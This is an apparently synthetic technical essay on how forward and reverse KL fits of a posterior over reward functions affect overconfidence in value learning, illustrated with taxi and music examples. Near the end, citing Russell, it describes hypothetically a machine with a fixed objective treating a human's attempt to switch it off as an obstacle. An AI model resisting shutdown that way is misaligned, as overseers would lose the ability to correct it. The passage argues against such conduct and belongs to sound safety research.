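# Forward and reverse KL divergence in learning human values: does mass-covering fitting prevent overconfidence about one reward function?

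## A belief over reward functions and two ways to approximate it

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution, q, approximates another, p. The forward divergence, from p to q, usually differs from the reverse divergence, from q to p, so when we approximate a complicated p with a simpler q, the result can depend heavily on which one we minimise. This choice matters for AI safety when p describes what a machine has learned about human wants. Minimising the forward divergence tends to give a q that spreads over every plausible account of those wants, while minimising the reverse divergence tends to give a q that settles on a single account. This difference is the basis for the argument that the forward fit is safer.

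A common way to represent what a person wants is a reward function: a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that suit the person better. Few people could write theirs down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gave driving as an example, since a driver balances several aims at once and would struggle to state the exact balance. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

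R(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

Each feature f is a measurable fact about the outcome x, such as the length of a journey, and each weight w is how much that fact counts. Once someone has chosen the features, learning the reward function means learning the weights.

Engineers usually look for one best w. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) write that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has been used in Google Maps navigation and several self-driving projects, and that work at this scale generally keeps a single estimate. In their view this is a problem because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data, and because real data is limited. The alternative is to keep a probability for every candidate w. This fits the computer scientist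 Stuart Russell's 2019 proposal that a machine should aim only at realising human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

A small example of the first problem comes from Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). An expert moves among four states and keeps returning to state 1. From there the expert's preferred action leads back to state 1 with probability 0.4, and to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. Perhaps state 1 is what the expert values. But a high reward at state 2 or at state 3 would explain the same behaviour, because state 1 leads to both. (A person who goes to the railway station every morning may love stations, though there are other explanations.)

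### From choices to a posterior

Bayes' rule turns a prior, the probability of each w before any evidence, into a posterior, the probability of each w after it. With D for the data:

p(w) = P(D | w) × prior(w) / P(D)

The prior is a judgement call. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when there is no information about the reward, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior, both of which peak at zero, when most states probably have negligible reward. The likelihood, P(D | w), requires a model of how people choose.

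For comparisons, in which a person judges one of two options to be better, the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives 0.5. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993, so under the model mistakes are possible but rare when the gap is large. Because the formula depends only on the gap, adding ten to the reward of every outcome changes no prediction, and comparisons can never reveal the overall level of reward.

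Suppose an automated taxi learns from one comparison. A passenger turns down a fast ride, which would save four minutes but brake hard twice, and chooses a smooth ride that saves no time and has no hard braking. The features are minutes saved and number of hard brakings, so the smooth ride has reward zero under any weights. Before the taxi sees this choice, three kinds of passenger are equally likely.

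| Passenger | w (minute saved, hard braking) | Reward of the fast ride | Chance of choosing the smooth ride | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry, hates braking | (0.5, −2) | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Does not care about time | (0, −1) | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| In a hurry, minds braking a little | (1, −1) | +2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The comparison nearly rules out the passenger who minds braking only a little, but it doesn't separate the other two, who want different things. If a route saves ten minutes but involves one hard braking, the passenger who hates braking but is in a hurry gains 3 and should accept it, while the passenger who does not care about time loses 1 and should refuse it. A taxi that kept only one best w would have to choose between these two arbitrarily, and would then have no record that they had been tied.

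Demonstrations need a slightly different model, because a person who acts is choosing among many actions with an eye to what follows. The Boltzmann model makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, w) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The sum runs over every available action b. β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. With only two actions, dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(βQ(s, a)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)))). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with βQ in place of the reward, so both models involve the same assumption about human error.

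Scoring a demonstration takes much more computation than scoring a comparison. Scoring a comparison under a candidate w requires the rewards of two known options, whereas scoring a demonstration requires Q, and finding Q means working out optimal behaviour under that w from scratch. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Brown and Niekum turned to pairwise preferences in 2019 to avoid this computation, though people then had to supply the preferences.

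### Why the posterior needs a stand-in

The taxi's posterior took a few lines of arithmetic because there were three candidates. Real weights vary continuously, and then the denominator in Bayes' rule becomes an integral over every possible w:

P(D) = ∫ P(D | w) × prior(w) dw

With two weights, a grid of 100 values for each gives 10,000 points, which a computer can evaluate easily. With twenty weights, the same grid has 10⁴⁰ points, and a neural network reward function may have millions or billions of weights. Algebra doesn't help much either, because a Gaussian prior multiplied by Bradley–Terry curves is not a Gaussian or any other distribution with a convenient formula. Ganguly and Earp (2021) note in *An Introduction to Variational Inference* that for many models, the integral needed to normalize the posterior either has no closed form or takes exponential time to compute.

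Ramachandran and Amir avoided computing the integral by sampling. Their algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves through the space of reward functions and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of the posterior at two points, and P(D) cancels out of that ratio. They proved that, for a uniform prior over suitably bounded rewards, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states. But Chan and van der Schaar object that the guarantee fails for infinite state spaces and soon becomes vacuous for finite approximations to them. The sampler also has to solve the planning problem again at every step, and it needs thousands of steps. When solving that problem means training a deep network, each solution can take hours.

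Variational inference gives up on p itself. The statistician picks an approximating family, a set of simpler distributions, and searches it for the member q closest to p, so that a hard integral becomes an optimisation problem. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, offers three examples of such families: the Gaussians, mixtures with a set number of components, and the fully factorised distributions. A factorised q treats every weight as independent of the others:

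q(w) = q₁(w₁) × q₂(w₂) × … × qₖ(wₖ)

Independence reduces the computation the search needs, but it also prevents q from representing some ordinary beliefs. The taxi's one comparison is evidence that 4w₁ + 2w₂ is negative, so passengers who put a high value on their time remain plausible only if they also hate braking. A factorised q cannot represent that dependence. Bajgar and colleagues avoid the factorised family for a related reason. The value of one action depends on the values of the actions that come after it, so they use a Gaussian over Q-values that keeps the correlations.

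### Two directions of one divergence

"Closest" still needs a definition, and here the two KL divergences part ways.

Forward KL: KL(p||q) = ∫ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)) dw

Reverse KL: KL(q||p) = ∫ q(w) log(q(w) / p(w)) dw

Forward KL is the average of log(p/q) over weights drawn from the posterior p. Reverse KL is the average of log(q/p) over weights drawn from the approximation q. Both are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. *FlowCPO* (2026), a paper on fitting generative models to preferences, explains that the key difference is which distribution is used to average the errors, so regions where q has little probability contribute little to reverse KL, however much probability the target has there.

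Where p is substantial but q is close to zero, the ratio p/q is enormous, and forward KL gives it full weight because it averages over p. In the taxi example, suppose q gives 98% to the passenger who hates braking but is in a hurry, and 1% to each of the others. Forward KL is then 1.57 (with natural logarithms). If the others get one in a million each, it rises to 6.5, and it grows without limit as their share approaches zero. Reverse KL is 0.67 for the first fit and 0.76 for the second, and it stays at about 0.76 however small their share becomes. The reverse KL penalty for dropping a reward function exactly as plausible as the favourite is therefore bounded and rather small.

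The opposite mistake is for q to give substantial probability to a passenger whom p almost rules out. Suppose a fourth passenger enjoys hard braking, and p gives that passenger a probability of one in a million. If q gives the same passenger a probability of 0.1 and divides the rest among the other three in the right proportions, reverse KL is 1.06. It rises to 2.44 if p falls to one in a trillion, and again there is no upper limit, because q/p grows without bound as p approaches zero. Forward KL stays at about 0.11 throughout. It is an average weighted by p, so the fourth passenger barely affects it, and nearly all of the 0.11 comes from the tenth that q has taken from the other passengers.

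Minka describes forward KL as avoiding false negatives, places where p has probability and q has none, and reverse KL as avoiding false positives, places where q has probability and p has none. If the approximating family contains p, minimizing either divergence recovers p. The choice matters when the family is too simple to contain p, which is the normal case in inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir describe the posterior there as typically multimodal, with several separate peaks, whereas a single Gaussian has only one. If the posterior has two distant peaks, a forward-KL fit stretches across both (mass covering), while a reverse-KL fit concentrates on one of them (mode seeking).

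Authors disagree about which KL divergence is "forward" and which is "reverse". For a fixed p and an adjustable q, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) calls KL(p||q) forward. So do Ganguly and Earp, and so do Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024). But *Machine Learning Econometrics* (2020) and *Expectation Propagation* (2014) call KL(p||q) "reverse", probably because they start from variational inference, where KL(q||p) is the usual objective and KL(p||q) reverses it. Minka's terms, "inclusive" for KL(p||q) and "exclusive" for KL(q||p), are harder to confuse. When a text uses "forward" or "reverse" instead, only the formula reliably identifies the divergence.

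### How reverse KL became the default

Variational methods began in the statistical physics of the 1970s and 1980s and reached machine learning in the 1990s, according to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021). Ganguly and Earp credit a 1999 paper by Michael Jordan and colleagues with introducing variational inference in its present form. Reverse KL suited it for a practical reason, which shows up once Bayes' rule replaces p in the formula:

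KL(q||p) = log P(D) − E_q[log P(D | w) + log prior(w) − log q(w)]

E_q means the average over q. The intractable P(D) is now a separate term that does not depend on q, so we can ignore it and maximise the average, called the evidence lower bound. Everything inside the average is computable, and q is easy to sample. This approach does not work for forward KL because its average is over p, the distribution we cannot compute. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Markov Chain Score Ascent*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

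The statistical drawbacks of reverse KL, the convenient direction, were already known. Kim and colleagues trace the view that forward KL gives better uncertainty estimates, because it is mass-covering, to work by David MacKay in 2001 and Minka's 2005 paper. Minka showed that six well-known algorithms differ in the divergence they minimise, but concluded that none of the resulting approximations is inherently superior and that the choice depends on which properties of p one wants to preserve.

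Inverse reinforcement learning developed separately. Russell named the problem in 1998, though control theorists had studied essentially the same one since the 1960s, and Ramachandran and Amir gave it its Bayesian form in 2007. Chan and van der Schaar brought the two lines of work together by fitting a q to the posterior over rewards, minimising KL(q||p), the usual direction. Bajgar and colleagues later criticised the spread of that fit as far too small, but they did not attribute this to the divergence. The method ties its rewards to a single estimate of Q, which alone removes much of the uncertainty. Since a narrow belief can have causes other than reverse KL, an experiment that finds one has not yet identified its cause.

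Overconfidence, in this setting, means giving reward functions that may be right less probability than the evidence and a sound model of choice warrant. A narrow belief is not overconfident if the data justify it. The argument for forward KL as a protection against overconfidence amounts to three claims:

1. Certainty about one wrong reward function is dangerous. A taxi sure that its passenger does not care about time has no reason to ask.
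2. Reverse KL produces such certainty. This requires a posterior with more than one serious candidate, and a family too simple to hold them all.
3. Forward KL prevents it. At best, though, a forward-KL fit covers what p covers, and if the prior or the model of choice has already excluded the right w, covering p will not bring it back.

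## What each fit keeps and what it loses

For simple posteriors, we can derive the best fit in each direction by hand and check how much false certainty reverse KL produces and how much of it forward KL prevents. The result depends as much on the approximating family as on the direction, and even the forward fit can be overconfident with the factorised family.

### Forward KL reproduces the mean and the covariance

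Forward KL splits into two averages over p:

KL(p||q) = E_p[log p(w)] − E_p[log q(w)]

The first average does not involve q, so minimising forward KL means making log q as large as possible, on average, at weights drawn from p. (This amounts to fitting q by maximum likelihood to an endless supply of samples from the posterior.) Take a single weight and a Gaussian q with mean m and variance v, and write μ and σ² for the mean and variance of p. Then

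−E_p[log q(w)] = ½ log(2πv) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2v)

Only the squared term contains m, and it is zero at m = μ. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives 1/(2v) = σ²/(2v²), so v = σ². The best Gaussian has the same mean and variance as p, whatever p's shape.

The same argument applies to several weights. The best Gaussian has the same mean for every weight as p and the same covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair. Minka gives the general rule for exponential families, which include Gaussians. Each family has a fixed list of features of w (for a Gaussian, w and w²), and the forward fit is the member whose average for each feature equals the average under p. Statisticians call this moment matching.

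When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the mean and variance of an outcome's reward depend only on the means and covariances of the weights. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, fitted by forward KL, matches these moments, so it gives the correct mean and variance for the reward of every outcome and for the difference in reward between any two outcomes. The shape of the reward distribution can still be wrong. If the reward function is a neural network, which is not linear in its weights, the mean and variance can be wrong too.

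### Reverse KL stays out of the gaps

The same split for reverse KL gives averages over q:

KL(q||p) = E_q[log q(w)] − E_q[log p(w)]

The first term falls as q spreads out, so reverse KL favours some breadth. But the second term imposes an unlimited penalty for putting probability where p has almost none, so the best q must be zero wherever p is zero, a property called zero forcing. A posterior learned from Bradley–Terry comparisons is never exactly zero unless the prior is, because the model gives every choice some probability. In practice, then, reverse KL heavily penalises q for putting probability in the gaps between peaks but doesn't rule it out. The penalty is usually enough to keep a single Gaussian on one peak, because it can't reach a second without also covering the gap between them.

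Reverse KL penalizes leaving out the second hump only lightly by comparison. Suppose *p* consists of well-separated humps, one of which holds a share *a* of the total probability. Near that hump, *p* is *a* times the hump's own density. If *q* copies the hump, the ratio *q*/*p* is 1/*a* wherever *q* has any probability, and the reverse KL is −log *a*, however far away the other humps are. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, use this identity for humps that do not overlap at all. The reverse KL is 0.51 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) for a share of 0.6, and 0.01 nats for a share of 0.99. If *q* keeps only one of a hundred equally probable humps, it is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

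The name "mode seeking" is slightly misleading, because reverse KL depends on a hump's share of the probability, not its height. If a broad, low hump has 60% of the probability and a tall spike has 40%, the Gaussian with the lowest reverse KL covers the broad hump, whereas the single most probable w is in the spike.

### A posterior with two humps

Suppose a passenger reached for the music control as soon as the ride began, but a fault in the taxi's log erased whether the volume went up or down. Let w be the reward this passenger gets from music. The passenger evidently cares, so w is probably not near zero, and experience with other passengers makes liking music a little more probable than disliking it. Write N(a, b) for a Gaussian with mean a and variance b, and let the posterior be

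p(w) = 0.6 N(2, 0.25) + 0.4 N(−2, 0.25)

The mixture's mean is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Its variance is 4.09, of which 0.25 comes from the width of each hump and 3.84 from the distance between them. The forward fit matches this mean and variance, so it is N(0.4, 4.09).

The best reverse fit is N(2, 0.25) to within rounding, with a divergence of −log 0.6, or about 0.51 nats. N(−2, 0.25) is another local optimum, with a divergence of −log 0.4, or about 0.92 nats. An optimiser that starts near −2 will probably stop there, and no one could tell from the fitted distribution that a better fit exists.

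| | Posterior p | Forward fit N(0.4, 4.09) | Reverse fit N(2, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of w | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Variance of w | 4.09 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Probability that w is negative | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.00003 |
| Probability that w is between −1 and 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL from p | 0 | 0.72 | 12.1 |
| Reverse KL from p | 0 | 2.1 | 0.51 |

The reverse fit is overconfident. It puts the chance that the passenger dislikes music at about 1 in 30,000, when the actual chance is 40%. This error matters for whether the taxi would ask the passenger. The forward fit gets the probability nearly right.

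The forward fit, however, overstates the chance that the passenger is close to indifferent. It gives a 37% probability that w lies between −1 and 1, while the posterior gives only 2%. At w = 0 its density is more than 700 times that of p. The most probable value under the forward fit is 0.4, where p is less than 1% of its own maximum, so a program that fitted q by forward KL and then kept only its peak would choose a reward function that almost certainly describes no passenger. Naesseth, Lindsten and Blei (2020) acknowledge in *Markovian Score Climbing* that when q is too simple, forward KL may stretch it to cover p, put mass where p is small and predict poorly.

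The forward fit gives too much probability to values of w that are unlikely under p, which leaves too little for the likely ones. Under p, w has a 57% chance of lying between 1 and 3 and a 38% chance of lying between −3 and −1. The forward fit gives these ranges 28% and 20%, about half their probabilities under p. This error is mild compared with that of the reverse fit, which gives the second range a probability of about one in a billion.

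The reverse fit is also unstable. If the shares of the humps are 0.51 and 0.49, the best reverse fit puts nearly all its probability on the passenger liking music. One more piece of weak evidence could change the shares to 0.49 and 0.51, and the best reverse fit would then put nearly all its probability on the opposite. The mean of the forward fit would move only from 0.04 to −0.04. Sheng and colleagues prove that factorised reverse fits jump in the same way when two humps are fully separated. The jump comes at a share of one half if each hump is itself factorised, and at some other threshold if not.

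### Factorised fits with several humps

The music example has one weight, so independence between weights never came up. With more weights, the best factorised fits look rather different.

Minka works through a case with two binary variables. The first, x, is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, and the second, y, always equals x. In the taxi example, x could be whether the passenger is in a hurry and y whether the passenger hates braking. A passenger then has both traits with probability 3/4 and neither with probability 1/4.

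Without other restrictions, the factorised distribution that minimises forward KL is the product of the marginals, meaning the distributions of x alone and y alone under p. Here that gives:

| Passenger | Posterior p | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry and hates braking | 3/4 | 9/16 | 1 |
| In a hurry only | 0 | 3/16 | 0 |
| Hates braking only | 0 | 3/16 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0 |

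The reverse fit (shown here normalised) drops the less probable passenger. Minka points out that adding y to the model therefore moves the reverse fit from a 3/4 belief in x = 1 to certainty, even though y carries no information that x did not already carry. A designer who describes the same trait with two redundant features could make a system more confident without giving it any new evidence.

The forward fit includes both real passengers, but it also gives 3/8 of its probability to two who cannot exist. The last row matters more for safety. The passenger with neither trait has a posterior probability of 1/4, but the mass-covering fit gives this passenger only 1/16. If ten traits always went together instead of two, the product of the marginals would give this passenger (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. Forward KL guarantees that q is positive wherever p is positive, but q can still be very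 small there. A mass-covering fit can therefore give almost no probability to a reward function that has a one-in-four chance of being right.

The reverse fit collapses onto one passenger because q is a product of independent factors. Sheng and colleagues prove this for two humps that differ in at least two coordinates, such as one where both weights are low and one where both are high. If a factorised q gives some probability to each hump, it gives some to the first weight being high and some to the second being low. Because the weights are independent under q, it must also give some probability to the first being high while the second is low. But p has no probability there, so the reverse KL is infinite. A q with finite divergence can therefore put probability on only one hump, even if each factor can take any shape, including one with two humps.

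When the humps overlap slightly, the fit still collapses almost completely onto one of them, and Sheng and colleagues bound the probability that can remain on the other. Their result applies to the optimum itself, so a better optimiser will not prevent the collapse. Their example uses two equal round Gaussians with variance 1 in each direction, centred at (−m, −m) and (m, m). At m = 3, the fit settles on one of them, and the optimiser's starting point determines which.

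### What no factorised fit can get right

Many posteriors have just one hump, with weights that are correlated. Here Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, have worked out exactly what a factorised fit can keep. They consider three measures of uncertainty:

- The marginal variance of a weight is its variance when nothing is known about the other weights.
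- The marginal precision of a weight is the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. For a Gaussian, its reciprocal is the variance the weight would have left if all the other weights were known.
- The generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a single number for the volume of the whole distribution. For Gaussians it carries the same information as the entropy.

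Let p be Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and let Λ be the inverse of Σ. Let q be a factorised Gaussian with variances v₁, …, vₖ. Both divergences are smallest when q has the mean of p. After that, up to constants,

KL(p||q) = ½ Σᵢ (log vᵢ + Σᵢᵢ / vᵢ)

KL(q||p) = ½ Σᵢ (vᵢΛᵢᵢ − log vᵢ)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives vᵢ = Σᵢᵢ for forward KL and vᵢ = 1/Λᵢᵢ for reverse KL. The forward fit therefore keeps each weight's marginal variance, while the reverse fit gives each weight the variance it would have if all the others were known. For two weights with correlation ρ, the reverse fit's variance is 1 − ρ² times the marginal variance, which shrinks towards zero as the correlation approaches 1 or −1.

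One might hope for some cleverer divergence that gets everything right. The impossibility theorem of Margossian and colleagues rules this out. If the weights of p are correlated at all, a factorised q can match at most one of the three measures:

1. If q matches every marginal variance, its generalised variance is too large and at least one of its precisions is too small.
2. If q matches every marginal precision, its generalised variance is too small and at least one of its variances is too small.
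3. If q matches the generalised variance, at least one of its variances and at least one of its precisions are too small.

The theorem covers any p with a finite covariance matrix, Gaussian or not, and it does not matter how anyone chose q. The conflict between variances and precisions has a neat proof. Take a Gaussian with covariance Σ (the claim concerns only Σ, so the true shape of p makes no difference). By the law of total variance, the variance of a weight is the variance left on average once the other weights are known, plus the variance of the prediction that the others provide:

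Σᵢᵢ = E[Var(wᵢ | the others)] + Var(E[wᵢ | the others])

The first term on the right equals 1/Λᵢᵢ. The second is never negative, and it is positive whenever the other weights help to predict wᵢ. So Σᵢᵢ ≥ 1/Λᵢᵢ, and the inequality is strict for at least one weight if any of the weights are correlated. In a factorised q, however, the variance of each weight is the reciprocal of its precision, so q cannot match all the variances and all the precisions when the weights are correlated.

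For two weights with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ, the true generalised variance is σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²). The forward fit gives σ₁²σ₂², and the reverse fit gives σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²)². The forward fit is therefore too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), and the reverse fit is too small by the same factor.

Margossian and colleagues also prove an ordering theorem for the Gaussian case. Besides the two KL divergences it covers the Rényi divergences, a family that runs from reverse KL to forward KL as a number α goes from 0 to 1, and two score-based divergences, which compare the slopes of log p and log q instead of their values. From the fit with the smallest marginal variances to the fit with the largest, the order is

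score-based (over q) < reverse KL < Rényi with smaller α < Rényi with larger α < forward KL < score-based (over p)

One value of α between the two KL divergences gives exactly the right generalised variance. That value is ½ for two weights, but for more it depends on the number of weights and their correlations, so choosing it in advance requires knowing a good deal about p. The score-based divergences at the two ends can give fitted variances of zero or infinity.

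A factorised reverse fit to a Gaussian always makes the marginal variances too small, but the size of the error depends on the measure. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, study a Gaussian in which every pair of weights has the same positive correlation ε. As the number of weights grows, the reverse fit shrinks each variance to a fraction 1 − ε of its true value, yet the error in entropy per weight goes to zero, because ignoring the correlations makes q's volume too large and this almost cancels the shrinkage. Someone who checked only the entropy would therefore think the fit was excellent and miss that its variances were too small.

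For posteriors that are not Gaussian, the ordering is only a tendency. Margossian and colleagues tested it on six distributions, one of them Gaussian. The entropies followed the predicted order in all six, but the marginal variances did so in only three. Two of the three failures had around a hundred unknowns. One of the successes was a logistic regression on German credit data with 25 unknowns. That is encouraging for reward learning, though it is only one dataset, because the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features is itself a logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. The failures show that "reverse KL underestimates every variance" is a theorem about Gaussians, though people often repeat it as a general rule.

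### Correct variances, wrong confidence

A forward-KL factorised fit gets the variance of every weight right, so one might expect it to be safe from overconfidence. However, a system rarely needs to know a single weight. It needs to know which of two options is better, and that depends on a sum. If the options differ by dᵢ in feature i, the gap between their rewards is Σᵢ dᵢwᵢ, and its variance under p is

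Σᵢ dᵢ²Σᵢᵢ + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ dᵢdⱼΣᵢⱼ

The factorised fit keeps the first sum and loses the second, which contains all the covariances. When the second sum is positive, the errors in the weights tend to add up, and the fit understates the uncertainty about which option is better.

If twenty weights each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation 0.5, the reward gap between two options that differ by 1 in every feature has a true variance of 20 + 190 = 210, a standard deviation of 14.5. The forward factorised fit gives a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.5. If the expected gap is 9 in favour of the first option, the true chance that the second is better is about 27%, but the forward fit gives 2% and the reverse factorised fit gives 0.3%.

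This problem arises whenever two weights are correlated in the posterior. If two options differ only in the corresponding features, reversing the sign of one difference reverses the sign of the covariance term without changing its size. So whenever the fit is too unsure about one pair of options, it is too sure about another pair by the same amount of variance. Comparisons naturally produce such correlations because each one constrains a combination of weights rather than any single weight. The taxi's comparison, for example, leaves the weights on time and braking negatively correlated, so a factorised forward fit would be too uncertain about options like those the passenger has already judged and too certain about some that are unlike them.

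Forward KL still has an advantage here. For a Gaussian posterior, each variance in the factorised forward-KL fit is at least as large as the corresponding reverse-KL variance, so the forward fit is at least as uncertain about every pair of options. It is therefore fair to say that forward KL is less overconfident than reverse KL for this family, though it can still be overconfident.

### When the direction stops mattering

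Forward and reverse KL have given different fits so far only because the family was too simple to contain p. When the family contains p, both directions recover it exactly. For example, they give the same fit when the posterior is Gaussian and the family is Gaussian with full covariance. In the music example, a family of two-part Gaussian mixtures with adjustable shares would contain p.

Sometimes enlarging the family slightly is enough. In the example with humps at (−m, −m) and (m, m), turning the axes by 45 degrees puts both humps on one axis. The new coordinates, which are proportional to the sum and the difference of the two weights, are independent under p. The factorised family in those coordinates therefore contains p, and reverse KL no longer has to drop a hump. The collapse came from a poor choice of coordinates, since the fit still uses reverse KL. Sheng and colleagues' method fits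 a rotation together with the factorised distribution.

Dhaka and colleagues (2021), cited by Margossian and colleagues, argue that in problems with many weights, it is easier to improve results by using a richer family of distributions under reverse KL than by switching to certain other divergences. If they are right, a designer worried about overconfidence should perhaps try a richer family first.

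A rich family guarantees that a good optimum exists, but an optimiser can still miss it. In *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026) fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to another mixture of two Gaussians in 512 dimensions, by descent on reverse KL. The target's humps had shares of 0.8 and 0.2, while the fitted mixture's two parts had fixed, equal shares. Both parts ended up on the same hump, even when they started broad enough to overlap both humps. The result was similar when the shares could change.

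Annealing worked. The optimiser first fits a flattened version of the target, proportional to p raised to a power β well below 1, whose peaks overlap, and then gradually raises β to 1. Fogliani and colleagues found that this avoids collapse if β stays small for long enough, and that a flatter starting target requires a longer schedule. Similar trade-offs appeared with normalising flows, a flexible family built from neural networks. Mode collapse under reverse KL can therefore happen because the optimiser fails to find a better fit, even when the family contains one.

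Reverse KL can also get something important right when the family is wrong. Margossian (2024), in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, proves that if p is symmetric about its mean, a reverse fit from a suitable symmetric family recovers that mean, even when q is factorised and p is not. If p also has elliptical contours, as a Gaussian does, and the family allows correlations, the fit recovers the correlation matrix as well. These results need regularity conditions. If the music posterior's two humps had equal shares, for example, it would be symmetric about zero, but the best reverse fit would still be centred near 2 or −2 instead of at the mean. Symmetry in p helps only if the fit inherits it, and Marks and Paccagnan (2026), in *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference*, give general conditions under which it does.

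### A small divergence can hide a large error

A fit can end with a low divergence and still be poor, because KL depends only on ratios of probabilities, not on how far apart two reward functions are. Suppose p gives probability 0.999 to weights near zero and 0.001 to weights near a million, perhaps because some side effect has a slim chance of mattering enormously. A q that copies only the first group has a reverse KL of just 0.001, even though its mean is about 0 and the mean of p is about 1,000.

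Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) show in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that this can happen even with a single hump. In one example, q is a standard Gaussian and p is a Student t distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. KL(q||p) stays below 0.12 while the variance of p grows without limit. In another, both distributions are Weibull, a skewed family on the positive numbers. KL(q||p) stays below 0.9, but the mean of q can be off by any number of posterior standard deviations. For comparison, they note that the divergence between a variational fit and the exact posterior can easily range from 1 to nearly 500.

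Switching from reverse to forward KL does not remove the danger in general either. Huggins and colleagues give a Weibull example in which the mean and variance can both be arbitrarily wrong while the Rényi divergence of order 2 from p to q stays below 0.4. Forward KL is never larger than that divergence, so it also stays below 0.4.

If p and q are both Gaussian, a sufficiently small KL limits the errors in the mean and variance. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) uses this to defend reverse KL for one class of models. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Jerfel, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a small forward KL bounds these errors as long as the tails of q are light enough, as they are for Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians. The corresponding bound for reverse KL puts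 the condition on the tails of p. This gives forward KL a practical advantage, because a designer chooses q and can check its tails but usually cannot check those of p. The forward KL bound also depends on the spread of q, so it may be too loose to be of much use for a very broad fit.

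## From a broad belief to safe action

A distribution over reward functions affects what a taxi does only through a decision rule. The case for mass covering therefore depends on how that rule uses a broad belief, and on whether q is accurate in the ways that matter for the decision.

### Why uncertainty should make a machine safer

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people write down a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Russell thinks there is very little chance of specifying a real-world objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with the wrong objective may act pre-emptively to make sure it achieves it. His remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls such uncertainty relatively unstudied, yet central to keeping control of increasingly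 capable machines. On this view, a machine with a fixed objective has reason to treat a human who tries to switch it off as an obstacle. If the machine is unsure of its objective, it has reason to treat the attempt as evidence about what people want.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about explanations of data in general in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and could check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action will do harm. Ordinary training does not push a learner to divide its belief between them, so it may settle by accident on the one that doesn't predict harm. A Bayesian system would average over both and report a substantial probability of harm. Likewise, given ambiguous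 instructions, a system could reject an action that is dangerous on only some of the plausible readings.

Bengio and colleagues write that the Bayesian training objective pushes the system to cover all plausible hypotheses. This is true of the exact posterior, but they expect to approximate it with variational methods, whose coverage depends on the divergence, the approximating family and the optimiser. They acknowledge that such methods have so far handled only fairly short theories in particular domains.

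Averaging might help even a system that never asks questions. Reward functions that score ordinary outcomes similarly can score extreme ones very differently. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. The first gives an ordinary day 10 and a world rebuilt to maximise smiling faces 1,000, while the second gives them 8 and −1,000. A system that kept only the first would rebuild the world. A system that maximises the average would not, because the ordinary day averages 9 and the rebuilt world averages 0.

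For any of this to protect people, several things have to be true:

1. The posterior gives the right reward function a reasonable probability.
2. Either the average over reward functions is already cautious, or the decision rule takes account of their spread.
3. People can supply information that the system lacks and cannot easily get elsewhere.
4. The fitted q preserves whatever features of p the decision depends on.

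The argument can fail even when the posterior is exactly right.

### Expected reward ignores the spread

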